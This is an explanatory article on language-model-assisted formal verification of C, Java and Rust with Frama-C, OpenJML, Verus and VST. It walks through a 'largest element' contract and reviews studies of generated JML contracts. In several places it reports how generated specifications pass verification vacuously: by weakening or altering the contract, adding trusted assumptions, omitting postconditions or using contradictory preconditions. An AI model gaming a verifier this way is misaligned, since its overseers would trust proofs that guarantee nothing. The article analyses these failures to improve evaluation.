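# LLM-assisted formal verification of C, Java and Rust programs with VST, Frama-C, JML and Verus

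## What program verifiers check and what a language model is asked to write

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification. The proof covers every input the specification allows, whereas testing covers only the inputs that are run. *How GUMBO Contracts are Translated to Verus Contracts to Support Formal Verification*, part of the documentation for HAMR, a toolkit for high-assurance embedded software, justifies going beyond testing on the grounds that a proof also covers boundary cases that testers did not generate.

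A program verifier constructs or checks such proofs for ordinary source code. Most verifiers read the code together with *annotations*, formal statements that someone has written into the source. Writing them has been the laborious part. *Verus* (2023), which introduced a verifier for Rust, includes a doubly linked list whose 151 lines of executable code needed 116 lines of specification and 118 lines of proof. The tool then checked the whole program in about five seconds. Researchers now use large language models to write the annotations for Java, C and Rust programs, and still leave the checking to the verifier.

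### A contract for the largest element of an array

The central annotation is the function *contract*, or specification, a formal statement of what a function requires of its caller and what it guarantees in return. The *precondition* must hold when the function is called, and the *postcondition* must hold when it returns.

Teachers of verification often use the example of a C function that returns the largest element of an array. The version below has the same structure as one from the University at Buffalo. Its annotations are in ACSL, the specification language of Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs. They are written in special comments, which a C compiler ignores.

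```c
/*@ requires n > 0;
    requires \valid(a + (0 .. n-1));
    assigns \nothing;
    ensures \forall integer k; 0 <= k < n ==> a[k] <= \result;
    ensures \exists integer k; 0 <= k < n && a[k] == \result;
*/
int largest(int *a, int n) {
  int max = a[0];
  int i = 1;
  /*@ loop invariant 1 <= i <= n;
      loop invariant \forall integer k; 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= max;
      loop invariant \exists integer k; 0 <= k < i && a[k] == max;
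      loop assigns i, max;
      loop variant n - i;
  */
  while (i < n) {
    if (a[i] > max) max = a[i];
    i = i + 1;
  }
  return max;
}
```

The `requires` lines give the precondition that the array has at least one element and that the memory from `a[0]` to `a[n-1]` belongs to the program. The `ensures` lines give the postcondition that no element exceeds the returned value, written `\result`, and that some element equals it. The `assigns \nothing` line means the function must not change any memory visible to its caller.

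Each of these lines rules out some incorrect programs. Without the `\exists` clause, a function that always returned the largest possible `int` would meet the contract. Prevosto points out in *ACSL Mini-Tutorial* that without the `assigns` clause, a function could overwrite the whole array with zeros, return zero and still satisfy both `ensures` clauses. Prevosto considers a specification complete if every function that satisfies it would be an acceptable implementation, but expects people to write mostly partial ones in practice.

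Contracts also let a verifier work on one function at a time. When it checks the body of `largest`, it assumes the precondition. When it checks a function that calls `largest`, it must prove the precondition at the call, and it can then assume nothing about the call beyond the postcondition. The Verus guide illustrates this with a function that multiplies a number by eight. The code returns 80 for an input of 10, but a caller's assertion that it does so fails until the function has a postcondition specifying its result.

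### The loop invariant and its three obligations

The contract describes the function as a caller sees it. To prove that the code meets the contract, the verifier has to reason about the loop. It cannot run the loop for every possible array, because `n` may be anything up to about two billion. Somebody therefore has to supply a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass through it. For `largest`, the invariant is essentially that `max` is the largest element examined so far, and the three `loop invariant` lines express this in terms of `i`.

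On the array 3, 7, 2 the loop makes two passes, and the invariant has to be true at three moments.

| Moment | `i` | `max` | Elements below index `i` | `n - i` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| After the first pass | 2 | 7 | 3, 7 | 1 |
| After the second pass | 3 | 7 | 3, 7, 2 | 0 |

The invariant may fail in the middle of a pass. During the first pass, `max` is briefly 7 while `i` is still 1, so no element below index `i` equals `max`. Incrementing `i` restores the invariant before the pass ends.

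A trace shows that the invariant holds for one array. To establish it for all arrays, the verifier proves three logical statements. Statements like these, which a person or a tool must prove before the program counts as verified, are called *proof obligations*.

1. Start. When control reaches the loop, `i` is 1 and `max` is `a[0]`. The precondition `n > 0` gives `1 <= n`, and the only element below index 1 is `a[0]` itself.
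2. Preservation. Assume the invariant and the loop condition `i < n`, run the body once, and prove the invariant for the new values. If `a[i] > max`, the new maximum is `a[i]`, which exceeds the old `max` and so everything before it. If not, `max` stays as it was and is at least as large as `a[i]`.
3. Exit. Assume the invariant and assume that `i < n` is now false. Then `i <= n` and `i >= n` together give `i == n`, and with `n` in place of `i` the last two invariant lines turn into the two `ensures` clauses.

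The `loop variant` line adds a proof of termination. The value of `n - i` must decrease on every pass and be non-negative when each pass begins, so the loop cannot run forever.

Frama-C's verification plug-in, WP, derives the obligations by working backwards through the code. WP stands for weakest precondition. *WP Plug-in Manual* (Baudin, Bobot and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the simplest property that must be true before a statement for a wanted property Q to be true after it, written wp(stmt, Q). For an assignment, the weakest precondition is found by substitution. If `i <= n` must hold after `i = i + 1`, then `i + 1 <= n` must hold before it, which the loop condition `i < n` guarantees for whole numbers. WP repeats the calculation back to the start of the function, leaving one formula to prove, P ⇒ wp(f, Q), where P is the precondition of the function f.

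A small mistake in an invariant can make the proof of a correct program fail. The most common mistake is writing `i < n` instead of `i <= n`, which the OpenJML tutorial for Java and Verus' *Loops and invariants* for Rust both discuss. On the array 3, 7, 2, the last pass makes `i` equal to `n`, so preservation fails. On an array with one element, the invariant is also false before the first pass. In Frama-C-discuss' *Newbie question*, a thread on Frama-C's old mailing list, a correction to the annotations of a similar maximum function replaced `0 <= j <= i` with `0 <= j < i`. In the example here, using `0 <= j <= i` would require 7 to be at most 3 before the first pass.

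An invariant can also be true but useless. The invariant `true` holds at the start and after every pass, but at the exit it gives the verifier nothing from which to derive the postcondition. The invariant has to supply these facts because a verifier keeps very little information across a loop. OpenJML, for example, discards everything it has established about the variables that the loop modifies and continues with only what the invariant provides. This is also why the `loop assigns` line matters. According to an answer to gdaras's programming-forum question *frama c acsl max example from manual not working*, the array example from Prevosto's tutorial failed in WP because the tutorial was written for Jessie, an older plug-in that, unlike WP, did not need `assigns` clauses for loops.

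### SMT solvers and proof assistants

Three of the four main tools here pass the obligations to an SMT solver, a program that automatically tries to prove or refute logical formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data. In effect, the solver looks for values that make an obligation false. If it can show that none exist, it has proved the obligation. Any values it finds are a counterexample. For a loop with the faulty bound `i < a.length`, for example, OpenJML's tutorial shows a failing case with index 15942 in an array of length 15943. The solver may also run out of time without finding a proof or a counterexample.

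Verifying even tiny programs takes a lot of reasoning. Xie and Wang (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?*, printed the proof that the solver Z3 found for a Rust function that has two short loops and replaces the last element of one list with the contents of another. The proof was 10,003 lines long, and 81.69% of those lines were low-level steps such as showing that a term equals itself. The person or model who annotates the program writes a few lines, and the solver fills in the rest.

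A verifier can fail to prove a true statement. Verus' *Example* on binary search shows this with two definitions of a sorted list. If the precondition and invariant state that every element is at most any later one, the proof succeeds automatically. If they state only that each element is at most the next, which is mathematically equivalent, the solver applies the fact repeatedly until it reaches its resource limit. Solvers also rarely find proofs by induction unaided. Whoever writes the annotations therefore has to find true statements and phrase them so that the solver can use them.

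A *proof assistant*, by contrast, is a program that checks every step of a proof written by a person or a machine. The relevant one here is Rocq, formerly called Coq. Its users write *tactics*, short commands that build pieces of the proof, and a small core program called the kernel checks the finished proof. The proof scripts are much longer than annotations for a solver, but users can prove statements that no solver would prove alone, and the result depends on less software being correct.

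### The same contract for JML, Verus and VST

The usual notation for Java is the Java Modeling Language (JML). OpenJML is a suite of tools that checks Java code against JML annotations, either while the program runs or statically with SMT solvers. Only the static check is relevant here. The contract and invariant of `largest` look like this in JML:

```java
//@ requires a.length > 0;
//@ assignable \nothing;
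//@ ensures (\forall int k; 0 <= k < a.length; a[k] <= \result);
//@ ensures (\exists int k; 0 <= k < a.length; a[k] == \result);

//@ maintaining 1 <= i <= a.length;
//@ maintaining (\forall int k; 0 <= k < i; a[k] <= max);
//@ maintaining (\exists int k; 0 <= k < i; a[k] == max);
//@ loop_writes i, max;
//@ decreases a.length - i;
```

The first group goes above the method and the second above the loop. A Java array carries its own length, so the Java version needs neither the parameter `n` nor the line about valid memory. Otherwise only the keywords change, because ACSL descends from JML through an earlier C tool.

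Verus extends the syntax of Rust itself, so that the annotations are part of the function.

```rust
fn largest(a: &Vec<i32>) -> (max: i32)
    requires a.len() > 0,
    ensures
        forall|k: int| 0 <= k < a.len() ==> a[k] <= max,
        exists|k: int| 0 <= k < a.len() && a[k] == max,
{
    let mut max = a[0];
    let mut i: usize = 1;
    while i < a.len()
        invariant
            1 <= i <= a.len(),
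            forall|k: int| 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= max,
            exists|k: int| 0 <= k < i && a[k] == max,
        decreases a.len() - i,
    {
        if a[i] > max { max = a[i]; }
        i = i + 1;
    }
    max
}
```

The function needs no `assigns` clause because the type `&Vec<i32>` already gives it read-only access. Rust's type checker settles most questions about which code may change which memory before Verus sends anything to a solver. Newcomers can be caught out because Verus, by default, verifies a loop separately from the function around it. A fact from the precondition is available inside the loop only if the invariant repeats it, as the line `1 <= i <= a.len()` does here.

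The fourth tool, the Verified Software Toolchain or VST, is a library for proving C programs correct inside Rocq. Its contracts stand apart from the C source, in Rocq files. In simplified form, the one for `largest` would be:

```
WITH p : val, xs : list Z
PRE   PROP (0 < Zlength xs <= Int.max_signed)
      PARAMS (p; Vint (Int.repr (Zlength xs)))
      SEP (int_array xs p)
POST  EX m : Z,
      PROP (In m xs; Forall (fun x => x <= m) xs)
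      RETURN (Vint (Int.repr m))
      SEP (int_array xs p)
```

`WITH` introduces a mathematical list `xs`, separate from the memory that stores it. `PROP` holds plain logical facts, such as the length of the list before the call and the properties of the maximum `m` after it. `SEP` describes memory, and `int_array xs p` is shorthand for "the memory at address `p` holds the numbers in `xs`". Because the same `xs` appears before and after the call, the array must have the same contents when the function returns.

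`SEP` comes from *separation logic*, a logic for programs with pointers in which each assertion describes part of memory. Its characteristic formula, P ∗ Q, means that P holds of one part of memory and Q holds of another part that does not overlap the first. Code that touches only the first part cannot affect Q, so a proof about that code does not need to prove Q again. In ordinary logic, the proof would have to show for every pair of pointers that they do not refer to the same place.

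A VST proof of `largest` would step forward through the C statements. At the loop, the person writing the proof would give the invariant to a tactic, which would leave the same three goals as before. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls these goals establishment, preservation and exit.

### What a proof from each tool rests on

A proof from any of these tools depends on things outside the proof, which for WP include the options the user chose. Baudin and colleagues' manual, for the Frama-C release of July 2026, begins with a function that swaps two integers through pointers. Its first contract does not require the pointers to be valid, yet WP reports four goals out of four proved and warns that it has not checked for run-time errors. By default it assumes that there are none. When the user asks for those checks and adds the missing precondition, the count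 rises to ten goals, four of them about memory accesses. WP also represents memory and arithmetic by simplified mathematical models. In the default one, a program cannot access the individual bytes of an integer, and Baudin and colleagues call an optional treatment of decimal numbers as exact reals "unsound". The proof also depends on WP generating the right obligations and on the solver, often Alt-Ergo, being right when it reports a proof.

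OpenJML likewise depends on its translation of Java into formulas and on the solver behind it. KeY, another well-known Java verifier, also reads JML. According to *Deductive Verification of Object-Oriented Software* (Beckert, 2015), KeY keeps the Java program inside the logic and executes it symbolically, step by step, whereas the other tools translate it into another form. Beckert describes KeY as semi-automated, since a user can guide a proof that stalls. Because the two verifiers work differently, agreement between them is better evidence than either result alone.

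Users of Verus must trust its encoding of Rust, the Z3 solver and the Rust compiler. Unlike WP, Verus checks for integer overflow by default. In the guide's multiply-by-eight example, it accepts the additions only after the argument is restricted to values from −16 to 15, because the results must fit into eight bits. Verus removes all annotations before compilation, so they do not slow the program down.

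VST requires the least trust. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, translates the C code into Clight, a simpler language whose meaning CompCert's developers have defined mathematically in Rocq. According to Li and colleagues, users must still trust Rocq's kernel, the definition of Clight, and the step from the C text to Clight. They don't have to trust VST's reasoning rules, which are proved sound relative to Clight in Rocq. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) explains what a finished proof shows. If the precondition holds and the functions it calls satisfy their contracts, execution never reaches a run-time error such as an invalid memory access, and any value the function returns satisfies the postcondition. The proof does not show that the function returns, so a version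 of `largest` that looped forever could pass in VST, whereas the `loop variant` line rules it out in WP.

### Three tasks under one name

Papers on language models and verification often speak of "automated verification" for three jobs that differ in what the model receives.

In *proof construction*, the code and the contract are both fixed. The model receives `largest` with its `requires` and `ensures` clauses and must write the invariant and, in harder cases, assertions and auxiliary lemmas. According to Xie and Wang, work on language models for Verus has focused exclusively on this task. If the verifier accepts the result, the code satisfies the original contract, provided the model has not altered that contract or added a trusted assumption, which is a statement the verifier accepts without proof.

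In *specification inference*, the model is given only the code and has to propose the contract as well. A successful verification then means much less, because the model can always propose a weaker contract. The postcondition `true`, for example, is provable for every function that cannot crash. The code is also the only evidence of what the programmer wanted, so the model may copy a bug into the contract. If somebody had typed `a[i] < max` in the body of `largest`, the function would return the smallest element, a model could accurately describe that behavior in a contract, and the verifier would prove every obligation.

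The remaining job is *verified code generation*, in which the model writes a new program and its proof from a description in words or a formal contract. The model can choose data structures and loops that are easy to reason about. Nobody working on an existing library has that freedom. Shlyakhtun and colleagues, whose C code was already in wide use, stress this contrast with projects that write verified code from scratch.

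Real projects mix these jobs. Li and colleagues argue that in VST one can hardly write a contract and its proof separately, since a proof that gets stuck often reveals a missing precondition. But a model's success rate on one job doesn't predict its success rate on another, since a model that proves nine out of ten given contracts may still write useless contracts.

### An unreliable writer and a reliable checker

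Language models make mistakes, and a slightly wrong invariant is useless. They can still help because the verifier automatically rejects wrong invariants, however many the model proposes. Suppose a model finds a workable invariant in one attempt out of five. Ten independent attempts would then include at least one success about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and the verifier would identify it without anyone reading the failed attempts. Attempts by one model at one program are not independent, so the real gain is smaller.

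The verifier's error messages also help locate mistakes. OpenJML's messages distinguish an invariant that fails before the loop from one that fails after a pass, and they point to the line in each case. *Beyond Basic Specifications?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting procedure as guess, verify and refine. The model proposes annotations, the verifier checks them, and after a failure the procedure either deletes the faulty annotations or sends them back to the model with the error message, until the program verifies or the attempts run out. In the paper's experiments on C programs, deleting annotations was more efficient, but having the model revise them was better at correcting errors. Human beginners work in much the same way. *Arrays* (Swaminathan, 2020) advises students of Frama-C not to expect a correct specification at the first attempt.

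The verifier cannot check whether the contract itself is right, because it only compares the code with the contract. *Selection Sort* (el Hakim, 2021), a sorting example in the OpenJML collection, has a postcondition that requires the array to be in descending order. As el Hakim notes, it does not require the output to contain the same elements as the input. A procedure that filled the array with zeros would satisfy it. El Hakim documented this omission, but when a model infers a well-formed contract that is wrong, the contract comes without such a note.

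People therefore still have a role in even the most automated projects. Shlyakhtun and colleagues let agents, which are language models that run tools and continue over many steps, build the proofs, but a person has to approve every change to a contract. Li and colleagues have models write the contracts too, and people then judge whether they match what the library is supposed to do. Prevosto observes that there is no definite answer to how complete a specification has to be, because it depends on what the specification is for. A contract for `largest` that leaves out the `assigns` clause may be good enough for a program that discards the array afterwards, but it is inadequate for a library that strangers will call.

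## Syntactic and logical validity of generated JML contracts

A JML contract generated by a language model is *syntactically valid* if it is well formed and OpenJML accepts it for checking. It is *logically valid* if it allows all intended behavior and forbids unintended behavior. OpenJML may accept a contract that describes the wrong behavior. A compiler can test syntactic validity in seconds, but somebody has to judge logical validity because it depends on what the programmer wanted.

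*Automated Generation of Code Contracts* (Greiner, Bühlmann and colleagues, October 2024) measured syntactic and logical validity separately for generated Java contracts. Its models are far behind today's, but it includes enough examples for readers to check its judgements.

### Training on existing contracts

Greiner and colleagues searched public code on GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket for lines containing `//@ requires` or `//@ ensures`. They found 29,636 such annotations on 14,270 Java methods in 73 repositories. They used these to fine-tune CodeT5 and CodeT5+, two open language models pretrained on source code, to generate a method's preconditions and postconditions from its text. Without fine-tuning, neither model could do this at all. The models did not learn to write loop invariants, and Greiner and colleagues used OpenJML only to compile the results, not to prove anything.

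Weka, a machine-learning library, contributed 19,653 annotations to the training data, almost two-thirds of the total, while the median project contributed 15. The next three largest contributors were all verification projects. Of the 73 repositories, 47 had not changed in the previous year. Greiner and colleagues checked the quality of only small samples of the collected contracts, so the models may have learned from some that did not compile.

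To test the models on data similar to their training data, Greiner and colleagues shuffled the methods, trained each model on four-fifths of them and had it annotate the rest. CodeT5+ reproduced the developer's annotation exactly in 59.8% of cases and CodeT5 in 57.8%.

### Which contracts compiled

Greiner and colleagues then ran the better CodeT5+ model on five projects outside the training set. Simple-Stack and Simple-TicTacToe come from a university programming course. The other three are widely used libraries for reading CSV files (Commons CSV), parsing web pages (jsoup) and testing Java code (Mockito). The table counts each precondition or postcondition separately.

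| Project | Compiled | Errors | Generated conditions | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-Stack | 4.8% | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Simple-TicTacToe | 97.9% | 1 | 48 | 30 |
| Commons CSV | 97.0% | 10 | 333 | 235 |
| jsoup | 98.4% | 36 | 2,182 | 1,288 |
| Mockito | 93.2% | 175 | 2,589 | 1,770 |
| All | 95.3% | 242 | 5,173 | 3,338 |

jsoup and Mockito account for 92% of the conditions and therefore largely determine the overall rate of 95.3%. The plain average of the five projects is about 78%, because only one of the 21 conditions for Simple-Stack compiled.

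That failure came from a single JML rule: the contract of a public method may not mention a private or protected field, because callers have no access to it. A developer can lift the restriction by adding the annotation `spec_public` to the field's declaration. CodeT5+ received one method at a time and could write annotations only above methods, so it could neither see the declaration nor add `spec_public` to it. *Enhancing Automated Contract Generation in Object-Oriented Programming*, a later project description from the University of Bern, calls the group's own results "far from perfect" and proposes giving the model the fields, the class or the whole project.

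Most errors elsewhere were simple syntax errors. Four messages accounted for 198 of the 242 errors: an illegal start of an expression (76), a missing character (48), an unexpected JML token (47) and a missing semicolon (27). Many of them arose in long conditions where the model had joined the parts with the wrong symbols. Greiner and colleagues also read about 100 faulty annotations from the three libraries. Some lacked the keyword `also`, which JML requires at the start of a contract when the method overrides an inherited one. Others used `\result` for a method that returns nothing, or compared a boolean result with a string.

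The model also invented names. For a method of the Tic-Tac-Toe game that reports whether play can continue, it wrote this postcondition:

```java
//@ ensures \result == (squaresLeft() > 0) ==> (squaresRight() > 0)
public boolean notOver() {
  return this.winner().isNobody() && this.squaresLeft() > 0;
}
```

The method `squaresLeft()` returns the number of squares that are still empty. The model seems to have treated "left" as a direction and generated its opposite, `squaresRight()`. The compiler caught the mistake only because no method has that name. If the model had used another existing method that returns a number, the line could have compiled even though it made no sense.

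### Weaker and stronger conditions

To assess logical validity, Greiner and colleagues used the two teaching projects, whose contracts teachers had refined over about 20 years. They first repaired the compilation errors by hand. One author then compared each generated condition *g* with the corresponding reference condition *r*, and another checked the result. The comparison has four possible outcomes, illustrated here with the method `largest`, whose reference precondition is `a.length > 0`.

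| Outcome | Implication | Example for `largest` |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | *g* ⇔ *r* | Precondition `a.length >= 1` |
| Weaker | *r* ⇒ *g* only | Postcondition without the `\exists` line |
| Stronger | *g* ⇒ *r* only | Precondition `a.length > 1` |
| Unrelated | Neither implies the other | Precondition `a.length < 100` |

A condition weaker than the reference is less complete, but a stronger one may be an improvement because the reference may be incomplete. Greiner and colleagues therefore called a stronger condition valid if it forbids only unintended behavior that the reference had overlooked, and invalid if it forbids intended behavior. For example, the precondition `a.length > 1` is invalid because `largest` works on an array with one element.

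The verifier will fail to prove a postcondition that is too strong, because the code does not satisfy it. A precondition that is too strong instead makes the method easier to verify, because the proof has fewer inputs to cover, and the mistake shows up only when somebody tries to verify a legitimate caller.

| | Equivalent | Weaker | Stronger, valid | Stronger, invalid | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
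| Preconditions | 25.0% | 5.0% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| Postconditions | 8.7% | 13.0% | 56.5% | 17.4% | 4.3% |
| All | 16.3% | 9.3% | 51.2% | 14.0% | 9.3% |

Greiner and colleagues emphasize that half of the conditions were valid and stricter than the teachers' reference conditions. Including the equivalent ones, about 67% were valid and at least as strict. But all the unrelated conditions were also invalid, so 23% of the total were wrong and not just incomplete.

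These percentages come from very few cases. The smallest counts that produce them are 20 preconditions and 23 postconditions, so the 51.2% would be 22 of 43 conditions. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, and two small teaching programs are not a random sample of Java code.

The output for the stack project was uneven. The model correctly wrote `requires size > 0` for `pop`, but it wrote nothing for `top`, which needs the same precondition. It also wrote no postcondition for `push`, which should guarantee that the new item is on top.

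A missing condition counts as `true`, which every reference condition implies, so both omissions are extreme cases of "weaker". A verifier would normally reveal the missing precondition of `top` by reporting that the code might read an item from an empty stack. But it would accept `push` without a postcondition even if the method ignored its argument and did nothing.

### A range check that admits too many rows

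Manual judgement can itself go wrong. As an example of a condition that matched the intended behavior, Greiner and colleagues cite this precondition from the Tic-Tac-Toe game:

```java
//@ requires row >= 0 && row <= gameState.length;
```

They describe the precondition as a correct check that the row lies on the board. In *Iterative Development*, the lecture slides for the game by Nierstrasz, a co-author of the study, `gameState` is a three-by-three array of characters. Java numbers its rows 0, 1 and 2, but the precondition also allows 3, which would crash the program if used as an index. The condition should use `<` instead of `<=`.

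In the slides, the methods that read and write a square take the row as a character from `'1'` to `'3'` and subtract `'1'` to get the index. Java stores `'1'` as the number 49, so the generated precondition would reject every legal row. According to the University of Bern's *P2 TicTacToe Examples*, which documents the game's versions, a later version uses integers instead. Greiner and colleagues do not specify which version they annotated, but the precondition is wrong for both, because with integers it allows four values for three rows.

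Two people had checked this example, but OpenJML would probably have caught the error, because an attempt to prove the method safe under this precondition fails at the array access. The error also affects the results. There are perhaps seven equivalent conditions, so moving one to another column lowers their share from 16.3% to 14.0%.

### Postconditions that restate the code

Many of the valid, stronger postconditions had a simple origin. The model had copied the expression after `return` into the contract. For `notOver()`, such a postcondition would be:

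```java
//@ ensures \result == (winner().isNobody() && squaresLeft() > 0);
```

A postcondition that restates the code is stronger than a reference postcondition that says less about the result, and it is valid as long as the code is right. Greiner and colleagues call this strategy "arguably naive" and say that it explains the large share of stronger postconditions. In their showcase example, a method `sign` returns 0, 1 or −1, and the model wrote three implications that give the result for zero, negative and positive inputs. The contract is correct and complete, but it is closer to restating the code than it looks, because it follows the code's three branches one by one.

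Callers can rely on a contract of this kind in their own proofs, and it will expose a later change that alters the result. But it reproduces any mistake already in the code, as in the earlier example of `largest` with a mistyped comparison. The 51.2% therefore shows that the model often described the code accurately. It is much weaker evidence that the model could have found a bug.

Greiner and colleagues also found rare conditions unrelated to the method, such as `requires true == true` and `ensures 2 == 1`. The second compiles, and it counts as stronger than any reference postcondition because a false statement implies everything. Without the validity judgement, it would look like an improvement.

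### Why exact matches did not predict equivalence

In that test, 59.8% of the generated annotations exactly matched the developers' own, so at least that share were equivalent in meaning. On the teaching projects, the exact-match rate was 16.3%.

The most likely reason is that the first test was much easier. Greiner and colleagues shuffled individual methods, so the same project could appear in both the training and the test data. Because Weka made up so much of the collection, most test methods probably had closely related methods in the training data. When they left Weka out, exact matches fell to 43.9%, although the training set also shrank to about 4,000 methods, which may explain part of the drop. They attribute the weaker results on the teaching projects to the model doing worse on unfamiliar projects and to the lack of trivial getters and setters, whose contracts often just state that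 a value is not null. Holding out whole projects would have better predicted how the model performs on new ones.

Scores for partial overlap are even less informative about meaning, because the faulty range check differs from a correct one by only one character. CodeT5+ scored 0.849 out of 1 on ROUGE, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share.

### What newer models have changed

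Syntax errors have since become rare for strong models, at least in some notations. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs and Test Oracles* (2026) reports them in 27% of attempts with GPT-4 and 1% with Claude Opus 4.5. Those annotations were for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, not for JML.

A JML contract has to compile before OpenJML can prove it, so verification rates give a lower bound on syntactic validity. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 120 Java methods from SpecGenBench, the test set of the contract generator SpecGen. In the October 2026 results, Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol produced verified contracts for 88% of the methods and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 86%. Unlike CodeT5+, both could run OpenJML and correct their mistakes. On 120 methods from another collection,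 the rates were 74% and 68%, but those failures may be failed proofs rather than syntax errors.

Syntax errors remain a problem in some settings. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found that 23% of errors were still syntax or type errors. VeriFast is a separation-logic verifier with its own notation. *Path2Spec* (2026) also begins its instructions to the model for repairing JML with syntax rules and forbidden patterns.

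Logical validity has improved less. Misu and colleagues tested contracts on concrete values instead of comparing them with a reference contract. They fix an input and an output and use OpenJML to prove whether the contract accepts the pair. A good postcondition should accept outputs that the correct program produces and reject altered ones. When the agents had only the verifier to guide them, 60% of Codex's contracts and 52% of Claude Code's on SpecGenBench passed verification and at least three-quarters of each kind of check.

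One verified contract from the same work has a precondition that is too strong and a postcondition that is too weak. The method `changeCase` swaps upper and lower case and returns any other character unchanged. The generated precondition allows only characters from `'A'` to `'z'`, so it excludes `'+'` and `'~'`, which the method handles correctly. The postcondition requires only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so a method that turned every lower-case letter into `'Q'` would satisfy it. For upper-case input, the contract allows any result.

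## Generating JML specifications with verifier feedback

CodeT5+ wrote each contract in a single pass and never received OpenJML's error messages. Most later systems for Java return those messages to the model and let it try again. Researchers still compare newer systems with *SpecGen* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which writes preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants for unannotated Java programs. Its experiments used the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

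### A conversation, then mutation

SpecGen prompts the model for JML annotations, giving four annotated programs as examples, followed by the new program. OpenJML then checks the model's answer. If the check fails, SpecGen sends the model the error message, with advice in plain English for common kinds of error. It sends only one error at a time to keep the messages short. The conversation can last up to ten rounds.

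Ma and colleagues noticed that the annotations from failed conversations were often almost right but used a wrong operator. After a failed conversation, SpecGen therefore stops prompting the model and changes the operators itself, a step called mutation. It uses four kinds of mutation, each with a weight.

| Kind | Examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative | `<` becomes `<=`; `a <= b` becomes `a - 1 <= b` | −1 |
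| Logical | "and" becomes "or"; an implication is reversed | −2 |
| Arithmetic | `+` becomes `-` | −4 |
| Predicative | `\forall` becomes `\exists` | −4 |

A variant's score is the sum of the weights of its changes. SpecGen tries the highest-scoring variant first, and this order favors variants with few, likely changes.

Suppose the model annotates the loop of `largest` with the upper bound `i <= a.length - 1`. This is equivalent to `i < a.length`, a common mistake, so OpenJML rejects it. SpecGen can then choose from five variants.

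| Variant | Changes | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `i < a.length - 1` | Comparative | −1 | Still too strong |
| `i - 1 <= a.length - 1` | Comparative | −1 | Correct |
| `i <= a.length + 1` | Arithmetic | −4 | True but too weak |
| `i < a.length + 1` | Both | −5 | Correct |
| `i - 1 <= a.length + 1` | Both | −5 | True but too weak |

Two variants tie for the best score. If SpecGen tries the wrong one first, OpenJML rejects it and SpecGen then tries `i - 1 <= a.length - 1`, a clumsy way of writing `i <= a.length`.

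This procedure can also damage a specification. SpecGen replaces each annotation that OpenJML rejects with a variant, and deletes the annotation if no variants are left. OpenJML may reject a correct postcondition just because the loop invariant is too weak to support it, and SpecGen may then alter or delete the postcondition. In the extreme case, SpecGen deletes every annotation and OpenJML accepts the program with no annotations.

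### What the 279 passes contain

Ma and colleagues tested SpecGen on 265 Java programs from SV-COMP, a competition for verification tools, and on the 120 programs of SpecGenBench, most of them LeetCode exercises. SpecGen had ten attempts at each program and passed if at least one result verified. It passed on 279 of the 385 programs, or 72%. The conversation alone accounted for 218 of these, and mutation added the other 61. Without the comparative changes, the total fell to 223.

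Two older tools that do not use language models served as baselines. Houdini fills templates such as `x < y` with the program's variables and deletes every candidate that OpenJML refutes. Daikon runs the program on tests and reports relations that held in every run.

| Program type | Programs | Daikon | Houdini | SpecGen | SpecGen attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-COMP | 265 | 51 | 56 | 179 | 40% |
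| No branches or loops | 26 | 10 | 14 | 24 | 92% |
| Branches only | 23 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 80% |
| Loop without branches | 24 | 0 | 10 | 23 | 74% |
| Loop with branches | 26 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 60% |
| Nested loops | 21 | 0 | 3 | 13 | 37% |
| All | 385 | 72 | 98 | 279 | |

SpecGen had the most difficulty with nested loops, which need invariants that fit together. It passed 13 of the 21 programs of this type, but only 37% of its attempts at them succeeded. Ma and colleagues report a 59.97% success rate across all attempts, but the rates in the table average only about 49.5% when weighted by the number of programs.

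*Path2Spec* later reran SpecGen on the same programs and counted a single run. SpecGen passed 160 programs (42%) with GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 197 (51%) with the August 2025 version of GPT-5.

Fifteen doctoral students rated the quality of specifications from one to five. SpecGen's averaged 4.54, close to the 4.83 for expert-written specifications, while Houdini's and Daikon's both averaged 2.32. But the students saw only 15 programs, all of which Houdini, Daikon and SpecGen had passed. These included programs that swap two values or convert a temperature, and none had nested loops because Daikon had passed no programs with them.

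In larger samples, the verified specifications look weaker. According to *Path2Spec*, 25% to 33% of the verified specifications SpecGen generated with GPT-3.5 Turbo had no postcondition or only `ensures true`. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the share was 13% to 19%. Misu and colleagues ran the prompts of SpecGen and two other systems on six models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of 14,936 verified specifications, including some from Houdini and Daikon, 22.7% had no postcondition.

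Houdini verified the most programs in that comparison, 113 of the 120 in SpecGenBench. It can delete a postcondition that OpenJML refutes, but OpenJML never refutes a precondition, so contradictory preconditions accumulate. In 90.7% of Houdini's verified specifications with a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input, so the proof covered no valid call.

### Measuring completeness with altered programs

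Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, introduced FormalBench, a test set that also measures how much wrong behavior a specification rules out. SpecGen mutates specifications, whereas FormalBench mutates the program and leaves the specification alone. The measurement has four steps:

1. OpenJML verifies the original program against the generated specification.
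2. A tool called Major makes many copies of the program, each with one small fault. These copies are called mutants.
3. OpenJML checks each mutant against the same specification.
4. The completeness score is the share of mutants that fail the check.

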